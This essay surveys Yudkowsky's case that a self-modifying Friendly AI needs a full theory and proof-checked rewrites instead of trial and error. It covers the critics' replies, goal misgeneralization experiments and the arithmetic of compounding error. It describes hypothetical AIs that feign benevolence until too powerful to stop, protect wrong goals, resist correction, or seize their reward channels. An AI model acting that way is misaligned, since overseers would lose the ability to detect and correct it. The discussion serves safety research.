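# Does a Friendly AI need principled design? The case against trial and error and probabilistic self-modification

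## What exactly was claimed?

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for a very powerful artificial intelligence whose goals are good for humanity and stay good. Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI theorist, developed the idea at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit he co-founded on 27 July 2000 (Timelines Wiki, *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*). In January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to avoid confusion with Singularity University, which had just acquired the institute's annual conference (MIRI, 2013).

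In the 2000s, Yudkowsky argued that nobody could make a Friendly AI by trying designs and keeping whichever performed best. The makers would need a full theory of why the AI worked. They would also have to restrict how it changed its own code, so that each change was almost certain to preserve its goals.

The argument concerns AIs capable of self-modification, which means changing their own code or building their own successors. If each version is also better than the last at making the next, the process is recursive self-improvement. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described where this might lead and called it an intelligence explosion. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) expected it to start from a "seed AI", a program that people design to improve itself. He expected it to go quickly because transistors switch billions of times a second while synapses fire perhaps two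 hundred times, and because a program can add hardware and a brain cannot. He advised designers to plan for a rise to superintelligence within weeks or hours, and he also thought a very fast rise was the most likely course.

Eurisko, a program the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, was a small precedent. It wrote new rules of thumb for itself and scored them by their usefulness. Lenat eventually found that one rule had reached almost the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable conjecture turned up. He solved the problem by setting aside a small core of code that the rest of the program could not alter. Yudkowsky thought this kind of protection would probably work in the early stages of any AI but fail in the long run, because he assumed that a mature AI would understand its own goal system and could rewrite any part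 of it.

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) gave two reasons why an AI's goals might be hard to correct later. The first is that an AI that can foresee the effects of changing itself would probably protect most goals it might have, including wrong ones. Gandhi, for example, would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people, because he does not now want people to die. The second is that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was too powerful to stop, so its makers might not notice a fault while they could still act on it.

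This is why Yudkowsky was already demanding in 2001 that the first version have no unrecoverable errors. He defended the demand as an engineer's caution. Someone forecasting a toll bridge's revenue should assume half the expected traffic, but someone designing the bridge should assume ten times the traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. The demand still depends on the forecast, so anyone who expects slow progress, with people able to switch off a faulty version and try again, has less reason to accept the rest of the argument.

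### The passage of 2004

The most compact version of the argument is on the opening page of *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an essay whose main subject is a proposed goal for a Friendly AI. The goal is roughly to act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Before describing it, Yudkowsky warned that choosing the goal was only one of three problems, and not the worst.

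The problem he listed first was to maintain "a well-specified abstract invariant in a self-modifying goal system". In mathematics and programming, an invariant is a property that stays true while other things change. Here it is the AI's optimisation target, the thing it searches for when it chooses what to do. Write A₀ for the AI that people build and A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on for the versions that follow, and let G(Aₙ) mean that version n has the intended target. The makers then need two things:

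- G(A₀) is true.
- For every n, if G(Aₙ) is true, then G(Aₙ₊₁) is true.

By induction, the two together cover every version of the AI, however much its speed, memory, learning methods and picture of the world may change.

The next item on the list was choosing something nice for the AI to do. The last, which Yudkowsky called the hard part, was designing a framework for invariants "that doesn't automatically wipe out the human species". He gave two examples of failure. An AI whose target is a reward button, which people press when the AI pleases them, may fill the solar system with ever-larger stored numbers that stand for total reward. An AI trained to make humans smile may find that tiny smiley faces satisfy its goal equally well, and cover the solar system with those. In both cases the target could survive every rewrite intact, and the failure would come from the makers not seeing what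 it permitted.

Yudkowsky then compared Friendly AI with "the easier problem of wiping out the human species", and listed four ways to do it.

A team can try possible designs, find a few things that work, and combine them until the result improves itself. The team need not know why the pieces work, but if it doesn't know which features of the program preserve its goal, it can't tell which edits would change that goal.

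A team can also design a coherent system that modifies itself probabilistically and keeps no fixed target. Yudkowsky's example was directed evolution, in which a program (or its makers) produces many variants and keeps those that score best. Such a system can be coherent because its makers may understand the selection procedure very well, but no step in that procedure protects the goal. He had worked through a case in 2001 in which someone copies an AI many times, mutates the copies blindly, and keeps the best chess players. Selection will remove whatever does not help with chess, and any set of goals the AI started with will be reduced to winning at chess.

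Yudkowsky's view of evolution was milder in 2001. He disliked the method and thought it inefficient for any AI past its infancy, but he allowed that Friendliness might survive it under the right precautions. The AI could start with a detailed picture of Friendliness and be tested in a decent range of situations. Its makers could exempt the goal system from mutation, or the AI could screen each mutation in advance for harmful effects. The 2004 list includes none of these allowances.

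A third team might do everything the first two neglected. It has a theory of intelligence, and its AI improves itself by deduction, so the invariant has about a 100 per cent chance of surviving each improvement. If the team then picks an invariant that does not do what they think it does, the theory only makes that mistake permanent, and everyone still dies.

The remaining way is brute force. As computing power grows, it takes less and less brilliance to produce something dangerous by blind search. In 2001 Yudkowsky guessed that the chess tournament, run at about 10²⁵ operations per second, might be enough to evolve a superintelligence, though probably not a Friendly one. In 2004 he wrote more bluntly that more computing power "helps not at all" with Friendly AI. If that is right, waiting favours the careless, because cheaper hardware brings them closer to success but doesn't help anyone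 trying to work out a theory.

### Three claims

The passage is a list of ways to fail, and Yudkowsky did not argue for it on the spot. Turned round into requirements, it yields three claims, which people often run together:

1. The makers must understand why the AI's algorithms work.
2. The algorithms must fit into a complete theory, one that covers the whole AI and the versions it will go on to build.
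3. The AI must not modify itself probabilistically.

The ban on probabilistic self-modification is explicit in the text, and the demand for understanding is nearly explicit in the remark about things that work for unknown reasons. The demand for a complete theory is more of a reconstruction. Yudkowsky mentioned a theory of intelligence only in describing the team with the badly chosen invariant, and he never wrote there that the theory had to be complete. But the demand follows from the assurance he wanted, because a proof that the goal survives every rewrite has to cover every part of the program that could affect the goal.

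The call for understanding and the ban on probabilistic change are also separable. A team might understand its learning algorithm, search procedure and memory individually but have no theory of how they behave once the combined program starts editing itself. Or it might have an excellent theory of a process that works by chance, much as population geneticists do for natural selection. The ban depends on understanding more than the reverse, because proofs about a system need premises that describe it correctly. An objection to the ban therefore doesn't affect the call for understanding, but a successful argument that a complete theory is impossible would weaken the ban too.

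Four years later, Yudkowsky (2008) drew the contrast more sharply in *What I Think, If Not Why*. In the default outcome, researchers "with shallow insights" build an AI that improves itself haphazardly, and its values may drift along the way. Eventually it becomes clever enough to guarantee its own changes, which freezes its values, whatever they have become. In the outcome he hoped for, deep insight goes into the design from the start, and the guarantees hold through a billion changes in a row. On this account, even the badly made AI ends up modifying itself safely by its own standards. The damage happens earlier, while it can change itself but can't yet do so reliably.

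All three claims state necessary conditions. The team with the wrong invariant meets all of them as far as its AI's workings go, and still causes extinction. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Technical definitions of FAI*, made the same point with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect reward-seeking agent. A buildable, self-improving version that provably keeps the invariant "maximise the reward channel" might redefine the channel as a counter inside itself and push the count upwards. The theorem would still hold, "but you would have proved something unhelpful". If the AI left the channel alone, it would reshape everything within reach to keep the reward high, with no regard for human lives.

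In the same message, Yudkowsky redivided the work into four problems. First, researchers would have to specify a class of invariants that a self-improving system could provably obey. Second, they would have to design a system that proved it obeyed one of them. Third, they would need a formal way to translate a human intention into an invariant, and a way to check the translation. Fourth, they would have to intend something good. Only the first two concern proof about the AI's own code, so even completely solving self-modification would leave a large part of Friendly AI undone.

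### Where chance is allowed

The AI Yudkowsky described holds probabilistic beliefs about the world, like any other reasoner. In one of the 2004 essay's many examples, it might estimate a 30 per cent chance that a person will want a banana tomorrow. When its estimates of what people want become too uncertain, a young Friendly AI calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down rather than guess. Many readers have wrongly taken the word "deductive" to mean that Yudkowsky wanted an AI that was certain of everything, or a proof that nothing could ever go wrong.

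Yudkowsky objected to chance in the way the AI changes itself. In *Re: A conversation on Friendliness*, Metaqualia (2004) posted a chat on the subject between Yudkowsky and a correspondent named James. The post went to SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI and related topics. James doubted that anyone could make a provably safe implementation. Yudkowsky replied that one would construct a process that obeys the invariant deductively, and whose later versions can also "be deductively proven to obey the invariant". The effects of the AI's actions in the outside world would remain uncertain. Mathematical proof could cover only those parts of reality that the AI controls almost completely, such as its own transistors.

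Yudkowsky and colleagues observed that nobody could tell by inspecting Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played Garry Kasparov, whether it would win. But inspection might well show that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones. A guarantee about a Friendly AI would likewise cover what the AI is trying to do, not whether it succeeds. They treated the two differently because an AI whose tactic fails can revise its picture of the world and try something else, but it may have to make a million consecutive changes to its own code without a single catastrophe.

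"Deductive self-modification" means accepting a change only when there is a proof, from stated axioms, that the change preserves the invariant. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, later studied a formal model of such agents, which approve a self-modification only if they can find a proof that it is safe in a defined sense. "Probabilistic self-modification" means accepting changes by a process that preserves the invariant only with some probability. Both definitions restrict only how an AI accepts changes, so an AI could generate candidate rewrites at random, for example by an evolutionary process, and still count as deductive if it discarded every candidate that came without a proof.

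Deductive methods could still fail, because chips fail and designers can misdescribe them. In 2004 Yudkowsky wrote "probability ∼100%", where the tilde means "approximately". In 2005 he proposed estimating the probability of both kinds of error and requiring that no single flipped bit could ruin the system. He was following the example of the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, who had designed a logic component with a failure probability of 10⁻⁶⁴ out of unreliable atoms. Yudkowsky kept that extreme figure for the machinery that every later version of the AI would depend on. In the same message, he was ready to accept something like 90 per cent for the check that an invariant matched its makers' intentions.

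Michael Wilson, an AI developer who shared these worries, wrote on a mailing list about general-purpose AI that a fully formal approach might be impossibly difficult. Designers would then need a hybrid theory, with provable constraints to narrow the AI's possible behaviour and a probability calculation, perhaps using experiments, to show that it would very likely stay Friendly. Wilson thought this would be clearly worse, because any real uncertainty would compound from one self-modification to the next. But he considered deduction the best available protection, not the only conceivable one, which is a weaker position than the 2004 list suggests.

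Yudkowsky did not expect the deductive part to be the obstacle. In 2004 he remarked in passing that keeping an invariant through self-modification was "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint". He was comparing it with the other two problems on his list, not calling it easy. Yet by October of that year Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: [agi] A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, was already describing a problem with the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved the rewrite worthwhile. To replace its own proof-checker, the program would apparently have to prove that whatever the new checker accepts is true.

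Nine years after the essay, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, reported partial solutions for agents that reason by pure logic. They wrote that the problem of finding a fundamental decision criterion "remains open" for "self-modifying probabilistic agents". Such agents have uncertain beliefs about the world, as Yudkowsky had always said a Friendly AI would.

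## Why was trial and error thought unfit?

If proof-based self-modification is so hard to work out, the case for it depends heavily on the alternatives being worse. In the 2000s, Yudkowsky had two alternatives in mind, evolutionary programming and neural networks. Both find a program by trial and error, and his objection starts with how they select it.

Evolutionary programming goes roughly like this:

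1. Generate a set of candidate programs, often at random.
2. Run each candidate on a series of tests and give it a score.
3. Keep the highest scorers and discard the rest.
4. Copy the survivors with random changes, then return to step 2.

A neural network is a large arrangement of simple arithmetic units. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. Training usually starts with random weights. The computer runs the network on examples, measures the error L(w), and works out for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower that error. It then moves all the weights a little way downhill:

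w_new = w − η∇L(w)

Here w stands for the whole list of weights, ∇L(w) for the slopes of the error, and η for the size of the step. Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate the slopes. This method, called gradient descent, is far more efficient than blind mutation, but the makers still supply only the examples and the measure of error, not the rule the network ends up following.

Two programs that give identical answers on every test get the same score, even if they differ everywhere else, so the score is no reason to prefer one to the other. The number of programs that tie in this way can be enormous. For example, there are 2⁹ = 512 black-and-white pictures three pixels wide and three high, and 2⁵¹² ways to sort them into "yes" and "no". If the makers check 100 of the pictures and require all 100 to be sorted correctly, 2⁴¹² ways remain, or about 10¹²⁴. Half of these put any given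 unchecked picture under "yes", and half put it under "no".

The count proves less than it seems to. *Counting arguments and AI* objects that reasoning from the number of possibilities would also rule out methods that work, such as the autocorrect on a phone. Learning methods favour some of the patterns that fit the data over others, rather than picking at random, which is why they can handle new cases. Safety depends on which pattern a method favours, and whether its makers can find that out before they rely on it.

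### The charges of 2008

Yudkowsky (2008) argued against neural networks and evolutionary programming in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He complained that neural networks are opaque. Their users have no idea how a network reaches its decisions, and nobody can easily make it transparent afterwards. As in his 2004 list, he objected that evolutionary programming does not exactly preserve the optimisation target. The resulting code does what its makers ask most of the time under the conditions they tested, but "the code may also do something else on the side".

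Selection cannot remove such extras if they never show up in a test, because they don't lower the score. In an ordinary program, an extra is a bug that someone can find and fix later, but in a program that writes its own successor, it could be a slight change of goal that the successor would start from. Yudkowsky therefore called evolutionary programming "intrinsically unsuited to the demands of Friendly AI", while granting that it was powerful and still improving.

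He also argued that safety could not be added at the end, by inventing a Friendly AI module when it was needed and attaching it to a polished design. He compared this to the Y2K problem, in which programmers had stored years as two digits and their successors paid heavily to repair the software before 2000. He feared that the field would end up with mature, publicly available techniques that could be combined into an unfriendly AI but could not be used for a Friendly one without redoing thirty years of research.

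Yudkowsky's 2006 draft pointed out that no general method can predict whether an arbitrary program will multiply correctly, yet chips multiply reliably because engineers choose designs they can understand. Civil engineers need to know that one particular bridge will carry 30-ton vehicles, and can do so without being able to judge every possible structure. Trial and error gives up this freedom to choose a design that is easy to analyse, because an intelligible program scores no better than an unintelligible one that passes the same tests.

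Yudkowsky worried about researchers who combine whatever works and believe, without any clear reason, that the result will be friendly. He did not think ignorance was fatal in itself, because researchers who know they can't build a friendly AI may hold back.

### Tanks and smiles

The chapter has two examples of what Yudkowsky called technical failure, where code runs exactly as written but does not do what its authors think it does.

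In the first, the US Army wants a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They train the network on half of each set and test it on the rest, and it classifies all 100 new photographs correctly. A network that guessed would do this about once in 10³⁰ attempts, so this one has certainly learned something. But the Pentagon runs its own tests and finds that the network does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

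Yudkowsky warned in a footnote that the story may be apocryphal, because he could find no first-hand report. It is therefore not evidence of how often such failures happen, but it shows how one could. Holding back some photographs for testing guards against a network that has merely memorised its examples, but not against a coincidence that runs through the whole collection, because the test photographs share it.

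In the other example, which is about an AI's goals, Yudkowsky criticised a real proposal. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had suggested building simple machines that learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as basic emotional values, so that human happiness would reward them and unhappiness would punish them. Yudkowsky asked whether the network would classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as the same kind of thing as a smiling human. If so, Hibbard's design could fail in the way Yudkowsky had described in 2004, except that the smiley faces would fill a galaxy instead of a solar system.

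In an email to Hibbard of 12 June 2006, Yudkowsky gave a worked version. The AI learns from fifteen labelled examples and later meets eighteen new things, among them galaxies and nanofactories. Two rules fit everything it has learned:

| What the AI meets | Rule A: human smiles | Rule B: anything shaped like a smile |
|---|---|---|
| 3 human smiles, in training | yes | yes |
| 12 dogs, cats, boats and cars, in training | no | no |
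| 2 human smiles, later | yes | yes |
| 3 tiny smiley faces, later | no | yes |
| 13 other things, later | no | no |

The later data doesn't show that Rule A is correct. That information has to come from the AI's earlier state, and the makers can't check that state if they don't know how the AI sorted the first fifteen examples. Yudkowsky also described the tank story in reverse, where someone who wanted to detect cloudy days might have used the same photographs and labels and found that the network had learned to detect tanks.

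A careful team could add smiley faces to the training set, but that only deals with a case somebody has thought of. Yudkowsky worried more about context change, in which a system is tested under some conditions and then acts under different ones. A young AI can obtain smiles only by doing things that please people, so both rules lead it to behave well. It cannot yet fill space with artificial smiles, so nobody can punish it for doing so. By the time the rules lead to different behavior, the AI is smarter than the people who would correct it and may resist them.

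Yudkowsky argued that an AI is its code, not a reader who can review the code and reject instructions that seem wrong. He was answering the common objection that such an intelligent machine would surely realise what its makers had meant. He allowed that someone might write code that makes an AI respect its makers' intentions, but regarded writing it as a major problem in its own right. For example, a program that defined success as the programmer's satisfaction might rewrite the programmer's brain to produce that satisfaction.

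### Hibbard's and Allen's answers

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that the tank story did not apply to his proposal. The tank classifier was one primitive network, whereas he had proposed reinforcement learning, in which a system learns whatever behaviour brings it reward. This framework separates an AI's motives from its means, and many algorithms fit it. He also found the smiley-face story contradictory, because it requires an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a person.

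Yudkowsky had already replied, on 6 June, that the tank problem was general to supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) when it works by local search, and that Hibbard had shown no algorithm that avoided it. More intelligence would not help, he argued, because a network the size of a galaxy could have learned the same wrong lesson from the same photographs. In his second message, he distinguished two abilities that Hibbard had conflated. Any superintelligence can tell a smiley face from a smile because the pictures differ, but it may still count both as worth producing. This distinction seems right, and it removes the contradiction.

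Hibbard had better answers than the one about stupidity. On 7 June he explained that he no longer wanted to hard-wire the recognition of happiness. Since 2004 he had proposed two simultaneous learning processes. One keeps learning to recognise people and their happiness, and is rewarded when humans agree with it. The other learns behaviour, and is rewarded for human happiness as the first process currently recognises it. On 15 June he added that people agree very widely about what a human being is, so an AI rewarded for classifying as people do would learn their clear consensus that a tiny molecular smiley face isn't human.

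Yudkowsky thought the new design moved the problem without solving it, because an AI rewarded for human agreement might build tiny loudspeakers that play sounds of approval. Continued learning is still better than a fixed detector, because people can correct mistakes as they appear, but it is enough only if they make the correction while the AI will still accept it.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky also wanted different degrees of assurance. Hibbard did not think permanent friendliness could be proved, so he considered "more likely" about the best anyone could achieve. He also doubted that Yudkowsky's demand for proof was compatible with effective reinforcement learning, which draws on mutations and "inspired, crazy ideas". This second objection is weak, because Yudkowsky's demand restricted only which changes an AI accepts, not how it comes up with them. Hibbard's doubt that such proofs exist is more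 serious.

The philosopher Colin Allen objected to the argument's picture of engineering. His comments appeared in 2012 alongside a later version of Yudkowsky's chapter, which contrasted evolution with engineers who use a rigorous theory to pick a design. Allen replied that engineers never start from a specification alone. They choose a platform left by earlier engineers, sometimes use it for a purpose it wasn't designed for, and test and refine it in cycles that are far from guaranteed to produce the best result. He thought Yudkowsky's warnings about wrong targets and untested contexts were sound but about as useful as telling a stockbroker to buy low and sell high.

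Allen's description of engineering is hard to dispute, and it weakens any suggestion that respectable engineers do without trial and error. But an engineer who tests a bridge usually also has a theory of loads, and can build another bridge if the first one fails. Yudkowsky's argument depends on a failure that leaves no second attempt. Allen saw this too, and complained that readers of the chapter must "flash forward" to a superhuman AI with no clue how the flash occurs. If the change takes years and passes through many intermediate systems, engineers get many of the test cycles that Allen described, and some of the contexts that Yudkowsky feared will turn up while people can still respond.

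### The analogy with natural selection

Natural selection is the most familiar case of trial and error producing minds. It selects for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how well an organism passes on its genes, counting copies carried by relatives. Over a very long time, it produced people who want food, sex, friendship and many other things, but who invented contraception and seldom think about spreading their genes.

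Yudkowsky drew the lesson for AI in his 2022 list *AGI Ruin*, arguing that even hard training on an exact, simple measure does not create a mind that keeps pursuing that measure when its surroundings change. He returned to the analogy in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with fellow MIRI researcher Nate Soares, whose fourth chapter is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For".

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, made the most thorough objection in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022). He argued that evolution never acted on human values directly. It shaped a learning process and reward circuits, and each person's values grew out of a lifetime of learning with them. Gradient descent acts directly on the AI's own network, so training an AI resembles one person's learning much more than it resembles the evolution of a species. Pope also thought human learning was better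 evidence because there are billions of cases and scientists can experiment on them, whereas humans evolved only once, long ago.

His best point is that evolution could not have selected for people who valued genetic fitness itself, because selection can only favour a trait that varies and no ancestral human had the concept of genetic fitness. The makers of an AI are in a different position if the AI has already learned the concept they want it to care about.

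Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, added that ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs rather than one system moved to a new environment, because each person learns afresh from their own experience. On this view, a modern taste for ice cream needs no special explanation. People eat it, their reward circuits respond, and they want more.

Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023). He wrote that if people are fresh training runs, then what a mind ends up valuing depends heavily on the details of its data and training conditions. He did not find this reassuring, because AI companies will keep changing both as they train more capable systems. He also argued that if humans had turned out to work consciously and hard at maximising their genetic fitness, it would seem crazy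 to learn nothing about AI from that, so the fact that they did not must also be some evidence.

Pope replied with an argument from probability theory. An observation E supports a hypothesis H only to the extent that E is more likely if H is true than if H is false, which the ratio P(E | H) / P(E | not H) measures. In their main dispute, E was the sudden growth of human abilities and H was the existence of general causes that would produce a similar jump in AI. Pope held that the peculiarities of evolution made E nearly certain with or without H, so the ratio was close to 1 and E was almost no evidence for H. He took the same view of human values.

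On values, Pope seems to have the stronger argument about how often trained AIs will miss their targets. If ancestral humans couldn't have valued genetic fitness, their failure to do so is weak evidence of how often AIs will fail. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which made the worry about trained networks widely known, itself noted that evolution seems to differ from machine learning here, because early humans could not infer from their senses that DNA existed.

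But Yudkowsky's case against trial and error in the 2000s did not depend on the odds. He wanted near-certainty that a goal would survive, so it mattered that a process could select for one thing over a very long time and produce minds that wanted others. Pope's preferred comparison supports the same concern, though less strongly. He granted that people do not simply maximise the output of their reward circuits. Most would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible reward and killed someone they loved. Their values are closely related to what has rewarded them, and someone who likes dogs would probably not use great power to abolish dogs. Learned values are therefore fairly predictable, though not identical to the measure that trained them.

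Other critics deny that evolution failed. According to *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, human intelligence made us enormously successful by evolution's own measure. It also argues that if intelligence regularly turned against reproduction, we should find ruins left by clever species that died out. *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* questions whether fitness was ever the target, and treats it instead as a measure of the strength of selection. Mowshowitz's reply to Pope contains a partial answer to the first paper. He argued that culture stayed closer to reproductive success when it changed slowly, and that far more people now live in cultures that are very bad at achieving it.

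The argument continued after the 2025 book. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares rest their central thesis on the analogy instead of on evidence. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training to a breeder's work. Unlike natural selection, a breeder can notice an unwanted trait and change the criteria for the next generation. This is a more accurate picture of an AI company, but context change remains a problem because breeders can select only on behaviour they get to see.

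### The same worry about trained networks

Around 2020, researchers restated the problem in terms of modern machine learning. Most of their experiments used small game-playing programs, but later studies adopted their vocabulary.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* distinguished the training process from the network it produces. Training searches for a network that scores well, and that network may itself search through possible actions for those that best serve some objective of its own. The paper called such a network a mesa-optimizer. Its designers have to get the training objective right and also solve the inner alignment problem, which is getting the network to adopt that objective. The paper described its own work as "still only speculative", and suggested that if mesa-optimizers are likely by default but avoidable, designers might do better to avoid them than to try to align them.

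*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) described a failure that researchers could produce deliberately. In conditions unlike those of its training, an agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. For instance, it may still avoid obstacles while heading for the wrong place. This could be more dangerous than incompetence, since a capable agent can do more harm in pursuing a bad goal.

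The standard demonstration of the problem in the tank story is an experiment that anyone can check. It uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. In the ordinary game the player starts at the far left and the coin is always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "run to the right" earn the same score. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and put the coin in the middle of the level, the trained agent typically ignored it and ran to the end.

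The score could mislead even after researchers had moved the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 per cent of its test levels. A baseline agent got it 55.50 per cent of the time. The difference could easily come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from a weak interest in coins, and when it missed the coin it kept moving right.

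The same experiments also produced remedies. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, agents trained with the coin placed randomly in the last fifth of the level could later find it anywhere. *CoinRun* tested a method that keeps learning from new levels without reward information, and its agent turned back for a coin where the standard agent stayed stuck. So a modest amount of variety can be enough to separate two goals, which Yudkowsky's examples give little reason to expect. But the people who chose that variety already knew they had to vary the coin's position.

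## Why would small chances of error add up?

Better training and testing might make mistakes about an AI's goal rare. Yudkowsky thought rare mistakes would still be fatal in an AI that rewrites itself, because every rewrite is another opportunity to make one. He put the argument most briefly in January 2013, in a forum discussion that Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala had started with an argument about safety measures that lack a full theory. If each self-modification has a conditionally independent chance of corrupting the goal, he wrote, the total chance of corruption over a billion modifications is about 1.

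A conditionally independent chance of error is one that remains at the next step even when every earlier step went well. Yudkowsky thought it possible to find methods that add no new chance of failure with each change, because an AI first modifies itself inside a computer chip, where events are highly predictable. His candidate was proof. Those methods might still fail for some other reason, but he considered an AI without them certain to fail.

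Matt Mahoney raised this worry before the forum discussion, on the mailing list where Wilson described his hybrid theory. He pointed out that the makers must get the first AI right, the first AI must get its successor right, and each successor must do the same, with no mistake anywhere along the chain.

Let pₜ be the chance that rewrite t corrupts the goal, given that the goal survived all the rewrites before it. The chance that it survives the first n rewrites is then

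Sₙ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This holds whatever causes the errors and however they are related, because each pₜ already takes the earlier successes into account. If the chance is the same every time, and small, the formula becomes

Sₙ = (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

Suppose each rewrite has a one-in-a-billion chance of an error that loses the AI's goal, and the AI rewrites itself a billion times. The goal survives with probability of about e⁻¹, or 37 per cent, so the chance of failure is about 63 per cent. Adding up the separate chances would give 100 per cent, which is too high because it counts a history with two errors twice. To keep the chance of failure down to 1 per cent over the same billion rewrites, the chance of error per rewrite has to be about one in a hundred billion.

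Yudkowsky's wording therefore needs a small correction. Any fixed chance of error per rewrite makes failure nearly certain eventually, but a billion rewrites are enough only if that chance is at least several in a billion.

### When the total stays small

An AI could escape this result if the risk shrank as it went on rewriting itself, and shrank fast enough. Two inequalities show how fast that is:

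1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ≤ Sₙ ≤ e^(−(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ))

The left side holds because the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate chances. The right side holds because 1 − x is at most e^(−x). If the sum of the risks grows without limit, the right side falls to zero, so failure is eventually certain. If the sum is finite and no single step is certain to fail, the chance of survival never falls to zero.

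For example, if pₜ = 0.01 × 6/(π²t²), all the risks together add up to exactly 0.01, because the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … sums to π²/6. The total chance of failure therefore stays below 1 per cent, even if the rewriting never ends.

| Risk at rewrite t | Failure within a billion rewrites | Failure if the rewriting never ends |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ each time | 99.995% | certain |
| 10⁻⁹ each time | 63% | certain |
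| 10⁻¹⁰ each time | 9.5% | certain |
| 10⁻¹¹ each time | 1.0% | certain |
| 0.01/t | 19% | certain |
| 0.01 × 6/(π²t²) | just under 1% | just under 1% |

To keep the total risk small, the risk of each rewrite must fall quickly. In the last row, the first rewrite can carry a risk of 0.6 per cent, but the billionth can carry only about 6 × 10⁻²¹. In the row above it, the risk also falls, but too slowly to prevent eventual failure, although that failure takes a very long time to arrive.

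An AI's makers don't strictly need a guarantee that lasts forever, because no AI will rewrite itself infinitely many times. If each rewrite had a 10⁻⁶⁴ chance of failing, the figure Yudkowsky borrowed from Drexler in 2005, the total chance of failure over a billion rewrites would be only 10⁻⁵⁵.

The risk from an error that all the versions share does not grow with the number of rewrites. Suppose the makers give the AI a set of axioms, and there is a 1 per cent chance that one of them is wrong in a way that would ruin the goal. If the axioms are right, they are right for every rewrite, so the total risk from this source is 1 per cent whether there are ten rewrites or a billion. In the formula, p₁ is 0.01 and every later pₜ is zero. Yudkowsky's argument does not apply to this kind of risk, which is why he could accept some uncertainty about whether the makers had chosen the right invariant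 but almost none about whether each rewrite preserved it.

One participant in the 2013 discussion objected that real errors could not be independent. Either the design has a flaw that spoils rewrites or it doesn't, so a run of clean rewrites is evidence that it doesn't. This is correct for large flaws. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the design has a flaw that spoils half of all rewrites, ten clean rewrites reduce that chance to about 0.1 per cent. But if the flaw spoils only one rewrite in a million, the chance is still almost exactly 50 per cent after ten clean rewrites.

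A clean record alone also does not make the risk fall fast enough. Suppose someone starts out treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If all the earlier rewrites went well, they should put the risk that rewrite t fails at 1/(t + 1). The sum of these risks grows without limit, and the chance of surviving n rewrites is only 1/(n + 1). To expect better odds, the makers need another reason to think the method is reliable, such as knowing how it works.

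The same participant suggested that the risk might shrink if the AI spent more computing power on checking each change as its total computing power grew. But somebody would have to design it to do so. An AI that accepted a risk of 10⁻¹⁰ with every change, to save computing power for other things, would still fail eventually.

### How many rewrites are risky?

Yudkowsky's figure of a billion rewrites was an illustration, and elsewhere he wrote of a million. At a one-in-a-billion chance of error per rewrite, a million rewrites carry a total risk of only 0.1 per cent.

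He also did not think that every change was equally dangerous. In October 2013, he and MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, discussed the institute's plans with three sceptical visitors, and Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* is the transcript. The visitors were Holden Karnofsky, who advised donors on where to give, and the researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. (Amodei later co-founded Anthropic.)

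Yudkowsky was most worried about the parts of an AI that directly control its behaviour or its self-modification, because an error there could distort the goals of every later version. Designers would have more freedom elsewhere. For instance, if one part of the AI accepts only correct proofs, anything can be used to find them, except a hostile superintelligence that can break out and damage the rest of the AI.

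Amodei asked about a trained vision system. Yudkowsky was basically happy to put one into a Friendly AI if its learning algorithm was well understood, it changed only its stored data, and it made no decisions about what to do. He would be much more nervous about a vision system made of programs that kept mutating. He distinguished learning within a fixed set of algorithms from changing the code, and he regarded each code change as a potentially critical failure.

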